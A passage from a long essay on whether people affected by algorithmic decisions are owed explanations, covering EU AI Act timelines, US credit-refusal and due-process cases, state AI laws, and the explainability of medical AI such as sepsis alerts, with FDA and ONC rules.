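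Much of this is not yet in force. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that the Future of Life Institute has reproduced, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the official text on EUR-Lex, lawmakers explain that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

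The amendments did not change Article 86. It is in a different chapter, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies, and people can formally use it already. In practice it is probably of little use to them yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. The amended Article 111 limits it further. If a system was already in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would let a bank introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and, if it left the design unchanged, never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86 for as long as it used the model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

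### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to prevent discrimination in lending, and in 1976 it added a right to a statement of reasons for a refusal. The statement was meant to expose discrimination and to help people correct errors and improve their prospects. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision, and if it refuses credit it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can request them. The right applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

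The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation says the lender must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

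The bank refused a loan to the woman with an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000 because she scored 30 and needed 42. An American lender could tell her that her income was too low for the loan and her debts too high for her income. She could check both figures and might catch a clerical error. But she would not learn why the bank set the threshold at 42, or that an income of 36,000 would have been enough, which a counterfactual explanation would tell her. The law therefore helps her challenge mistakes more than it helps her plan, and it leaves her without a justification of the bank's policy.

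In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, said in guidance that lenders could not use a model too complex for them to give specific reasons. Guidance is easy to reverse, and the CFPB withdrew several rules and guidance documents in 2025. But the duty to give reasons does not depend on the guidance, because the statute and Regulation B both impose it.

The Bureau amended Regulation B itself on 22 April 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three key changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important for automated lending in effect ends liability under the Act for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a policy that applies to everyone disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The other two narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for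 disadvantaged groups. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the new rule severely weakens fair-lending enforcement.

A bank that secretly required a higher credit score from black applicants would still be breaking the law. But if a bank marks down everyone from certain mostly black postcodes without intending to discriminate, an applicant may still learn that her postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, but she can no longer base a claim under the Act on the effect alone. The value of a notice therefore depends on what the rest of the law forbids. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the general point that an accurate account is meaningful only if its recipient can act on it, for instance by challenging the decision or having an error corrected.

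### Due process for teachers and defendants

When an American government body takes away someone's liberty or property, the Constitution requires due process, which usually includes notice of the grounds and a chance to answer them. Teachers in Houston relied on this requirement when their school district used a scoring system like the one in Washington in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores from pupils' test results and kept its algorithms as trade secrets.

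In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court refused to throw out the claim that using algorithmic scores to dismiss teachers was procedurally unfair. Precedent entitled the teachers to know the grounds for dismissal in enough detail to show any error. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, but the teachers could not recalculate their scores without the algorithms and data. The court compared them to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests that nobody could repeat because the laboratory had destroyed the samples.

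The court was also concerned that the scores depended on one another. As a simplified example, suppose three teachers' pupils improve by 4, 6 and 8 points, and the district rates each teacher by the difference from the average. The average is 6, so the second teacher's rating is 0. If someone mistakenly enters the third figure as 14, the average rises to 8 and the second teacher's rating falls to −2. Every figure about her own pupils is still correct, so she could not discover the error by inspecting her own file.

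The court did not think that SAS had to publish its secrets. It thought that if a public body bases important decisions on algorithms too secret for due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy. Later in 2017 the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. The teachers had also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal, but lost that argument because the constitutional test of rationality is very lenient. In this case, the law protected teachers more against scores they could not check than against inaccurate scores.

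Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. He pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part, and the judge who sent him to prison mentioned that COMPAS had rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the rating had been one of several considerations. But the court said a score could not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and it required that judges be warned that the method was secret, that the scores described groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how COMPAS classified minority offenders.

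The two rulings can be reconciled, since the Houston scores could lead more or less directly to a teacher's dismissal, while a judge has other grounds for a sentence. But the reasoning in *Loomis* is less convincing. Like the Houston teachers, a defendant who sees only his own data cannot tell whether the system handled the data properly. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody could rerun the sentencing to check. Written warnings may also have little effect, since people in Ming Yin's experiment adjusted little to what they read about a model's accuracy.

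### Colorado and California

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, but that law never took effect. It would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination from 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while the case continued. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

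The new law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, education and public benefits. Companies must tell people beforehand that they use it (DLA Piper, 2026). If the outcome is adverse, they must also explain what role the technology played and offer a meaningful human review. The state's attorney general must write rules on the content of some notices, and the law makes special accommodations for creditors and insurers (Holland & Knight, 2026). As with Article 86, a company might describe the technology's role accurately without explaining why it rated an applicant badly. Much depends on how seriously the human reviewer takes her objections.

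California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that businesses must comply with by 1 January 2027. They apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they are closer to the GDPR than to the Colorado law. A person can ask about the system's logic and how the business used the output to decide about her, though the business does not have to reveal trade secrets. She can often opt out as well. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so someone refused by a bank may gain less from the regulations than a rejected job applicant.

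Colorado's change of approach, like the amendment of Regulation B, reduced the pressure on companies to check how their systems treat whole groups, while individuals kept or gained a right to information about their own cases. Taylor, Krishnan, and Karlan and Kugelberg would all have reason to regret this, because they would rather examine outcomes than rely on explanations.

### Legal reasons and statistical models

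Some critics think that even accurate explanations of machine learning cannot meet the law's requirements. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), described a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason and interpret. The mismatch is especially awkward in law. Suppose a welfare office may stop a claimant's benefits if she fails to cooperate. A caseworker has to ask what the claimant was supposed to do, whether she did it and whether she had a good excuse. A model trained on old files would estimate how likely caseworkers would have been to record a failure to cooperate, perhaps from missed calls and her postcode. Even a perfect description of that calculation would not establish that she had failed to cooperate. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* therefore argues for justifiable AI in place of explainable AI, using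 credit scoring as its example.

One can reply that the law has never required a full causal account of a decision, even from judges. The Court of Justice wanted CK to be able to contest her score, and decided that the complete formula would not help her do so. The Houston court wanted teachers to be able to show an error. On this view, the law requires that people be able to contest decisions, and the welfare office can make that possible without translating its model into legal language. It has to name the appointment the woman missed and let her show that she was in hospital that day.

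This reply seems right about how much an institution must explain, but the explanation must still be true of the actual decision. CK is entitled to the principles "actually applied", and American lenders must disclose their actual reasons. In American discrimination cases, an employer who gives a respectable reason for a dismissal can still lose if the court finds that the real reason was the worker's race. The law therefore demands more than Muralidharan and Savulescu, who would let a bank use a second model to justify a refusal on grounds that the first model never used. They could answer that those grounds become the bank's actual reasons once a banker has read and accepted them. That would be plausible if she would have refused the loan on those grounds anyway, but if she would have approved it without the first model's recommendation, the letter omits what changed her decision.

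## What doctors and patients are owed

A bank and a loan applicant have partly opposed interests, but a doctor is supposed to be on the patient's side. Suppose a hospital uses a machine-learning model to check patients' records for early signs of sepsis. It flags Peter, who is 70 and had a hip operation two days ago. His doctor examines him and thinks he doesn't have sepsis. Peter has a fast pulse and a slight fever, but so do many people after surgery, and he says he feels better than yesterday. If she is wrong and does nothing, he could die, but if the model is wrong and she follows it, he will get strong antibiotics that he doesn't need and that may damage his kidneys.

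The doctor needs reasons to follow or overrule the alert. Peter needs to be able to choose his treatment according to his own values. If he is harmed, someone has to be accountable. People who call for explainable medical AI often have all of these needs in mind, but information that meets one need may be useless for another.

### Grounds for following or overruling an alert

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, hold that a doctor who knows of a more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable source than herself should normally adopt its conclusion, as a general practitioner defers to a specialist who reads scans. They have in mind future systems, which they assume will surpass doctors. One early sign they cite is a system for referring patients with eye disease, which had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists.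 But the differences between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes.

Peter's doctor is in a similar position, because she has examined him and the model has only his record. Some invented figures show how likely she is to be right when she disagrees with an alert. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients like Peter have sepsis, and that the model flags 40 of these along with 95 of the others. About 30% of its alerts are then correct. Suppose also that doctors who examine the flagged patients rightly dismiss 76 of the 95 false alarms but wrongly dismiss 10 of the 40 real cases. Of the 86 patients whose alerts are dismissed, as Peter's was, 10 have sepsis, or about 12%. The doctor is probably right, but Peter's risk is still about ten times that of a patient whom the model never flagged. She should therefore neither obey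 the alert nor ignore it, and can instead send blood to the laboratory and examine him again in an hour.

She can reach this conclusion without knowing how the model works, as London, and Durán and Jongsma, would expect. But she needs to know how earlier alerts turned out in her own hospital, which she can't learn from a manufacturer's accuracy score. Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that doctors need an *institutional explanation*, which gives them reasons to rely on a system in the setting where they work. The hospital and the developers would have to disclose the assumptions behind the system, how they measured its accuracy and how they audit it. For instance, Peter's doctor would want to know whether anyone had tested the model on patients who had just had surgery, since an operation causes some of the same signs as an infection. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered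 AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation, together with other measures, can provide the kind of explainability that doctors' and patients' autonomy requires.

However, an institutional explanation is the same for every patient. A doctor can learn from it that most alerts are false, but not whether a particular alert is false.

### Whether an explanation of one alert would help

The hospital could add a list of the readings that contributed most to Peter's score. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned against relying on such explanations. They think explanation methods can help people study how a model behaves in general, but not decide whether to believe a single prediction. According to Da Silva, they argue that many of these methods show what was relevant to an output but not why, or whether it should have been. People supply their own reasons, which they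 can then use to justify what they were going to do anyway. If the list shows Peter's pulse and temperature, one doctor will attribute them to the operation and dismiss the alert, while another will see them as early signs of sepsis.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this criticism applies mainly to certain kinds of data, such as images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, we don't know whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in that part of the picture. But an entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a doctor may be able to judge whether it is a sensible basis for the output.

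The reply is strongest when the doctor can check the entry itself. Suppose the list includes a dangerously low blood pressure, but she measured Peter's blood pressure ten minutes ago and it was normal. She checks the record and finds that a nurse entered another patient's reading, so she can correct it and run the model again. Or the list might include a blood count that has been falling since the morning, which she had not noticed. In both cases, she learns something without having to trust the explanation. Ghassemi and her colleagues are right that a list of plausible factors does not show that an alert is correct, but it can still show her where to look. Busy doctors may not use it this way, though, since in experiments explanations have seldom helped clinicians catch errors.

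Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on this debate and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They conclude that explainability is not necessary as long as a clinician makes the decision. One of their arguments is that when a system recommends a treatment, a doctor who has other information to go on can give the patient her own reasons. If she has none, she could not assess the system's explanation anyway and would have to rely on the system's track record.

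This leaves out the most useful case, in which the doctor knows enough to check an explanation but not enough to reach the recommendation alone. Peter's doctor might never have suspected sepsis from his record, but she can easily tell that the blood pressure is not his. The argument does show that she can sometimes manage without an explanation. Some people who want explainable AI would let her use an opaque system as a writer uses a spellchecker, accepting a suggestion once she can confirm it herself. That works if blood tests can show whether Peter has sepsis, but it works less well in very early sepsis, when an alert could do the most good but she may have little to confirm it with.

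Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson proposed in 2022 that whether an explanation is good depends on who needs it and what for, using the example of a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. Cinà and colleagues similarly suggest that software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans might not need to be explainable, whereas a model that predicts complications might, if doctors have to evaluate the reasons for its predictions. Peter's doctor has to decide what to do in the next hour, so she needs the readings behind the alert and the record of past alerts. A committee deciding whether to keep the model needs to know which patients it misses. This approach sensibly avoids arguing about explainability in the abstract, but people can also disagree about the purpose. A manager who wants to save nurses' time and a doctor who wants to avoid missing any patient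 will ask for different information, and somebody has to decide between them.

### Choosing by one's own values

Bjerring and Busch are mainly concerned with patients. They describe two ideals of *patient-centred medicine*: treating patients as people with their own values and circumstances, and treating them as equal partners who share information and deliberate with the doctor. An opaque system need not threaten the first ideal, because doctor and patient can reject a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values. But Bjerring and Busch think it threatens the second, because a doctor who doesn't understand a recommendation can't explain it to anyone else.

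Bjerring and Busch give the example of a patient named Mary. A highly accurate network, which not even researchers understand, puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, and her doctor can't answer when she asks why it is so high. In a second version, the network ranks treatments, with removing both breasts far above the hormonal treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each but can't explain why the hormonal treatment scored so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary can't make a properly informed choice.

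Blackman and Veerapen answer that informed consent has never required so much. Doctors often diagnose *idiopathic* conditions, which have no known cause, or reach a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives. By some estimates, as many as two in three patients have a symptom that their doctors never explain in biomedical terms. We usually think these patients can still consent to treatment, so it seems inconsistent to deny this when the diagnosis comes from an opaque model.

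The comparison works well for Mary's first question. Many people with cancer never learn why they got it, and they can still weigh the risks and benefits of treatment. The comparison works less well for her second question. Suppose the hormonal treatment scored low because many women in the records stopped taking the tablets when the side effects became unpleasant. If Mary is determined to keep taking them, the prediction could be too pessimistic for her, but she can't tell unless she knows what the ranking depends on. A patient has a stronger claim to the reasons behind a prediction if she could change what it depends on, or if she knows something about herself that isn't in the model's data.

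Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, also think that reliability is not enough, but conclude instead that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to understand why it does. They imagine two cancer patients, Hal and Sal, who each have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give them another six months, with a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has nothing in particular to wait for, while Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months. Chemotherapy would plausibly benefit Sal but not Hal, although their medical facts are the same.

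Reliable advice may not be enough for doctors or patients if it comes without an explanation. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years and tells her to trust him that one option is best for her. He is right, and she has every reason to believe him, but he still seems to be treating the decision as his. If he explained how the treatment fitted what she cared about, she could weigh it herself.

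This is a good objection to the idea that a patient needs only reliable advice. It does not show that every patient must hear the reasons, since Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that patients differ in how involved they want to be. A patient who asks her doctor to decide has still exercised her authority, but the doctor in the example never gave the patient that choice.

Another proposal, from the ethicist Rosalind McDougall, is to build the patient's values into the system. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A questionnaire that covered everything a patient might care about would be too long to use, and her answers might soon be out of date. A patient who did not want six more months of suffering may feel differently on learning that her daughter is pregnant. A model can take some preferences into account, but the doctor still has to talk to the patient.

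Muralidharan and colleagues also make the argument about proxies that Dave's case illustrated. If Hal learned that a model had recommended palliative care largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data, he might reject advice that was right for him. They add that withholding irrelevant and distracting information from a patient is not paternalistic.

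But the badminton may be relevant. Muralidharan and colleagues themselves note that researchers may have overvalued the ability to play a favourite sport when they measured quality of life. If so, an assumption about what makes life worth living is in effect built into the model, and Hal is the best person to say whether it is true of him. He might care little about badminton and a great deal about seeing his brother again. The doctor should therefore explain why palliative care seems to suit him, and be willing to tell him about the badminton if he asks. If she decides for him which of the model's grounds are relevant, she risks the paternalism that Muralidharan and colleagues want to avoid.

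Peter's doctor has fewer obligations of this kind. Nearly everyone wants to survive an infection, and a long discussion could delay treatment. She may only need to tell him that a computer system has flagged possible sepsis, that she thinks it unlikely, and that she wants to do some tests before giving him a drug that could harm his kidneys. If he were very frail and the next step were intensive care, she would have to ask much more about what he wanted.

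### More than a laboratory test

Doctors do not normally tell patients how a laboratory analyses their blood, and many could not. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI to a hammer, on the grounds that we ask whether the person using the tool did a good job, not how the tool works. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* claims that there is no precedent for asking patients' permission before using a technology to diagnose or treat them, though it still recommends telling them openly about AI. Genetic tests are an exception. Doctors commonly ask for specific consent to them, but they do so because the result may affect the patient's relatives and future, not because the equipment is complicated. By the same standard, the use of a model does not in itself entitle Peter to an explanation.

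For his doctor, however, an alert differs from a laboratory result, which usually gives her a new fact. The sepsis model combines facts that are mostly in the record already. If the alert is based on the pulse and fever she has just attributed to the operation, treating it as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice. If it is based on laboratory trends she has not looked at, it should worry her more. She therefore has a reason to ask what went into the score.

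Blackman and Veerapen think an opaque model is most like a clinical practice guideline. They reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who interpret the images understand the physics. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them without feeling bound by them. But even a guideline based only on opinion states which patients it is for, so a doctor can see whether hers is one of them. With an opaque model, she may not know which features of the patient determined the model's output.

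Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who defend a patient's right to contest a diagnosis made with AI, ask for more than patients usually hear about a blood test. They think a patient should be able to obtain four kinds of information, which in Peter's case might look like this:

- **The data the system uses**: his pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results since the operation.
- **Its possible biases**: whether it misses sepsis more often, or raises more false alarms, in some groups of patients.
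- **Its performance**: about 30% of its alerts on wards like this one are correct.
- **The division of labour between the system and the staff**: the model raises an alert, and the doctor examines him and decides.

The hospital could provide all of this without tracing how the model arrived at Peter's score. He could use this information to point out a wrong entry or ask for another doctor's opinion. He could not dispute how the model weighed his readings, but he hardly needs to if another doctor can assess him from scratch. The right is harder to exercise when no doctor can make the diagnosis independently, as in Mary's case.

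Ploug and Holm also argue that patients may refuse any use of AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning. Bjerring and Busch mention that such a refusal could release a doctor from her duty to follow a superior system. The right to refuse protects patients who distrust AI, but only if the hospital can still offer good care without it.

The doctor must also decide whether to tell Peter that she has overruled an alert. If a colleague had examined him and suspected sepsis, we would expect her to mention it before sending him home. It seems she should also mention an alert from a model with a known record when the remaining risk is serious and he has a decision to make, such as whether to stay another night. But in the invented figures, the model flags 135 of every 1,000 patients, mostly by mistake. Telling patients about every alert that a doctor had checked and ruled out would frighten many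 of them needlessly.

### Answering for harm

Blackman and Veerapen describe a worry that an opaque model exposes doctors to blame whether they follow its recommendations or reject them. Suppose the doctor rejects a good recommendation and sends Peter home without further tests, and he nearly dies of sepsis. The harm seems to prove that she should have followed the recommendation. But if she had followed a bad one, she could not have shown that the model's reasoning was sound.

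They reply that a good decision can have a bad outcome, and that what matters is whether she decided reasonably. That seems right. A doctor who examines Peter, orders blood tests, writes down why she doubts the alert and comes back an hour later has acted carefully, even if he turns out to be one of the 12%. We don't need an explanation of the model to distinguish her from a careless doctor who dismisses the alert without seeing him.

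An explanation can also increase a doctor's responsibility for a mistake. If the screen showed the doctor a blood pressure that was obviously not Peter's and she treated him because of it, she would be more to blame than if she had seen only a score. A hospital might therefore be tempted to add explanations to its alerts mainly to shift blame to staff who have no time to read them. It should not be able to shift blame this way unless it gives staff the time and training to use the explanations.

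The hospital and the manufacturer also bear some responsibility. Da Silva thinks a provider should be liable for using a tool on people it hasn't been validated for, whether or not anyone understands how the tool works. To establish this in Peter's case, investigators would need the test results and a record of the data the model received, but perhaps not an explanation of its reasoning. However, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes the division of professional and legal responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnosis as not yet fully resolved.

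Hospitals must also justify their choice of systems to the public. Maclure accepts that individual doctors and judges often can't explain themselves fully, but argues that institutions make up for this through appeals, reviews and open procedures. He says nothing similar exists for opaque AI. Da Silva replies that medicine already has such institutions. Researchers test a new drug or device, regulators and funders assess it, and professional standards govern its use. Each step can provide reasons for using it, even if nobody knows how it works. He imagines a tool that keeps performing well on varied groups of patients, although a SHAP analysis gives a strange explanation of its recommendations. He would investigate further but would not take the tool off the market.

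Da Silva extends the argument to the rationing of care. A widely used framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin requires that rationing decisions be public, rest on relevant reasons people can be expected to accept, and be open to appeal, and that regulation guarantee these three conditions. He thinks hospitals can meet the framework's requirements with opaque tools.

Da Silva's argument is convincing for the sepsis alert, because the hospital can defend using it by showing that fewer patients die. It is less convincing for rationing. Suppose Peter develops sepsis, and the hospital gives its last intensive-care bed to someone else because a model predicts she will benefit more. His family can learn the rule and read the test results. But an appeal would be nearly useless if the reviewer could only check that the staff had entered his data correctly. The reviewer would need either an explanation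 of the prediction or the time and expertise to make a separate one. Da Silva claims only to defend the use of "at least lower risk" tools, which do not include a model that allocates the last bed.

### What patients and the public prefer

People asked to choose between accuracy and explanation in medicine often choose accuracy. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues held two five-day citizens' juries in Britain, with 18 jurors in each, and published the results in 2021. The jurors heard evidence and then voted on systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the scenarios about diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in those about recruitment and criminal justice.

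Their reasons help explain the difference. They thought explanations gave people a chance to learn and improve their prospects, and made it easier to find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, which is the kind of planning Vredenburgh wants to protect, whereas a patient having a stroke mostly needs the right diagnosis quickly.

Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found something similar in seven studies with 2,475 participants, published in 2022. People valued interpretability, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But if more interpretability meant less accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

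A Danish survey by Ploug, Holm and colleagues had somewhat different results. Respondents chose between imaginary hospitals that used AI in different ways. They cared most about a doctor keeping final responsibility, and second most about the system's decisions being explainable. The results of such surveys depend on the options offered, because people will give up more explanation for a large gain in accuracy than for a small one. But this survey suggests that people who accept opaque systems in principle may still want a doctor they can question.

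This research does not settle what Peter is owed. The jurors could assume each system was as accurate as stated, whereas a real patient has to rely on whoever measured it. They were also choosing a policy for everyone, and a person can prefer the more accurate system as a policy but still want to know why it flagged them. A majority also cannot waive a patient's right to understand his own treatment. The findings are better evidence against banning accurate but opaque systems on patients' behalf.

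Patients can now also ask a language model for an explanation. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well this works in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain, first reported in 2025. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left important details out of what they told the model or failed to pick out the right one of its suggestions. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones are much more capable, but patients still have to know which details to give them.

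Peter could use such a model to find out what sepsis is and what to ask his doctor. He could not learn from it why the hospital's system flagged him unless it had access to that system and his record, though it might well produce a plausible guess. The hospital would still have to tell him what the alert was based on and why his doctor disagreed with it.

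## Rules for medical AI

Whether American regulators review a medical program depends partly on whether doctors can check the reasons for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. An exempt program may not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use ordinary medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines, and support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Its developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

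Under this rule, a developer does not have to show the FDA that a program works if doctors can check the program's reasons and it meets the other conditions. If doctors cannot check the reasons, the developer needs the kind of test evidence that defenders of reliability ask for. The exemption is sensible if doctors who can check advice usually catch bad advice, but the experiments give little reason to expect that.

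### What a doctor must be able to check

The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It recommends that developers state in plain language whom the program is for, what information it uses, how they built it, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. The program should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Developers can still use a complex or proprietary model. Much of what the FDA recommends is the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning want doctors to receive.

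One of the FDA's examples shows why general information is not enough. A program uses a woman's medical record and the radiologist's findings to suggest what to do after her annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors know its purpose and have time to think. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the developer has not made clear which information the program takes from the record, or described the data in enough detail for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Doctors also can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

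By contrast, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can be exempt if it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in published guidelines. A doctor can read the guidelines and decide whether they fit her patient. If the mammogram developer added a list of the most influential variables, the doctor would have much less information for judging the result, and the example does not specify how the developer should check that the list is faithful. Because the FDA does not review exempt programs, developers normally judge for themselves whether their explanations are good enough.

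The FDA does take automation bias into account. It excludes programs for urgent decisions from the exemption because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the advice. It mentions sepsis alerts as an example, so the program that flagged Peter would be a device no matter how well it explained its alerts.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against programs that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the programs meet the other conditions. One example is a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would enforce the rules if the program predicted a heart attack within 24 hours, or used genetic data whose relevance nobody had established. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it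 unusual to make such changes without seeking public comment. But the law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies.

The genetic example is a good place to start requiring tests. Doctors know why smoking matters, so they can judge advice based on it, but somebody has to test a genetic pattern that nobody understands.

### What the makers of regulated devices disclose

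Manufacturers of devices that the FDA reviews must tell professionals what each device is for, how to use it safely and what its risks are. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for many devices. No general rule requires manufacturers to explain each output, although the FDA can set extra conditions for particular kinds of device.

Published evidence about medical AI devices is often limited. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a doctor with an 85-year-old patient often cannot find out whether the device was tested on people that old. Those who would judge medical AI by its reliability should object to this as strongly as those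 who want its decisions explained.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test because it can receive and produce so many different things. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on an approach inspired by how doctors qualify. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, manufacturers would first run benchmark tests and then confirm the results in clinical use. The FDA would assess the finished product, not just the language model inside it. It also cites proposals for supervised practice and periodic re-examination. The paper does not change any policy, and the FDA's page on it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. By early November, the FDA had received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

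Passing a medical examination is weaker evidence of competence for a program than for a student, though treating them alike has some appeal if machines and people should meet the same standard. An examination can cover only a small part of medicine. We trust a student's result because a student who answers the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones too. We can't assume this about a language model, as Hill's comparison of human and artificial minds would suggest. Passing an examination also doesn't excuse a licensed doctor from answering patients' questions about her decisions.

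### Facts about the tools in health records

Hospitals get many of their predictions from tools in their electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary programme to certify this software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of American hospitals use certified products. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. These include who paid for it, what data its makers trained it on, how they tested it and what its known limits are. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a new rule will abolish this requirement on 28 December 2026, along with the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

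ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that the requirement discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination already deal with safety. An earlier proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC removed 14, but still dropped the requirement for information about AI tools. A large majority of commenters on this part of the rule opposed it, and California's attorney general (2026) called transparency "the building block for accountability".

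ONC is probably right about busy clinicians, but some commenters replied that the information was mainly for the people who buy tools and check their safety. A 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues shows why these people need it. The study tested a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. A list of facts about the model would not have revealed this failure, but a committee that knows where and how a developer tested a tool can see what it still has to check in its own hospital.

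ONC's appeal to the discrimination rule is also awkward, because ONC is removing information that helped hospitals comply with it. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to disclose the use of demographic data, among other facts. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same facts in their contracts, which a large hospital system can do more easily than a small rural hospital.

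### Which European patients can ask for an explanation

In the European Union, an independent body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before anyone can sell it. The AI Act automatically classifies devices with AI that need this assessment as high-risk, according to MedDeviceGuide. Industry associations wanted device law to be the only route to compliance, but Taylor Wessing reports that lawmakers decided to apply both laws. From August 2028, manufacturers will therefore have to provide clinical evidence under device law and meet the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and information for hospitals.

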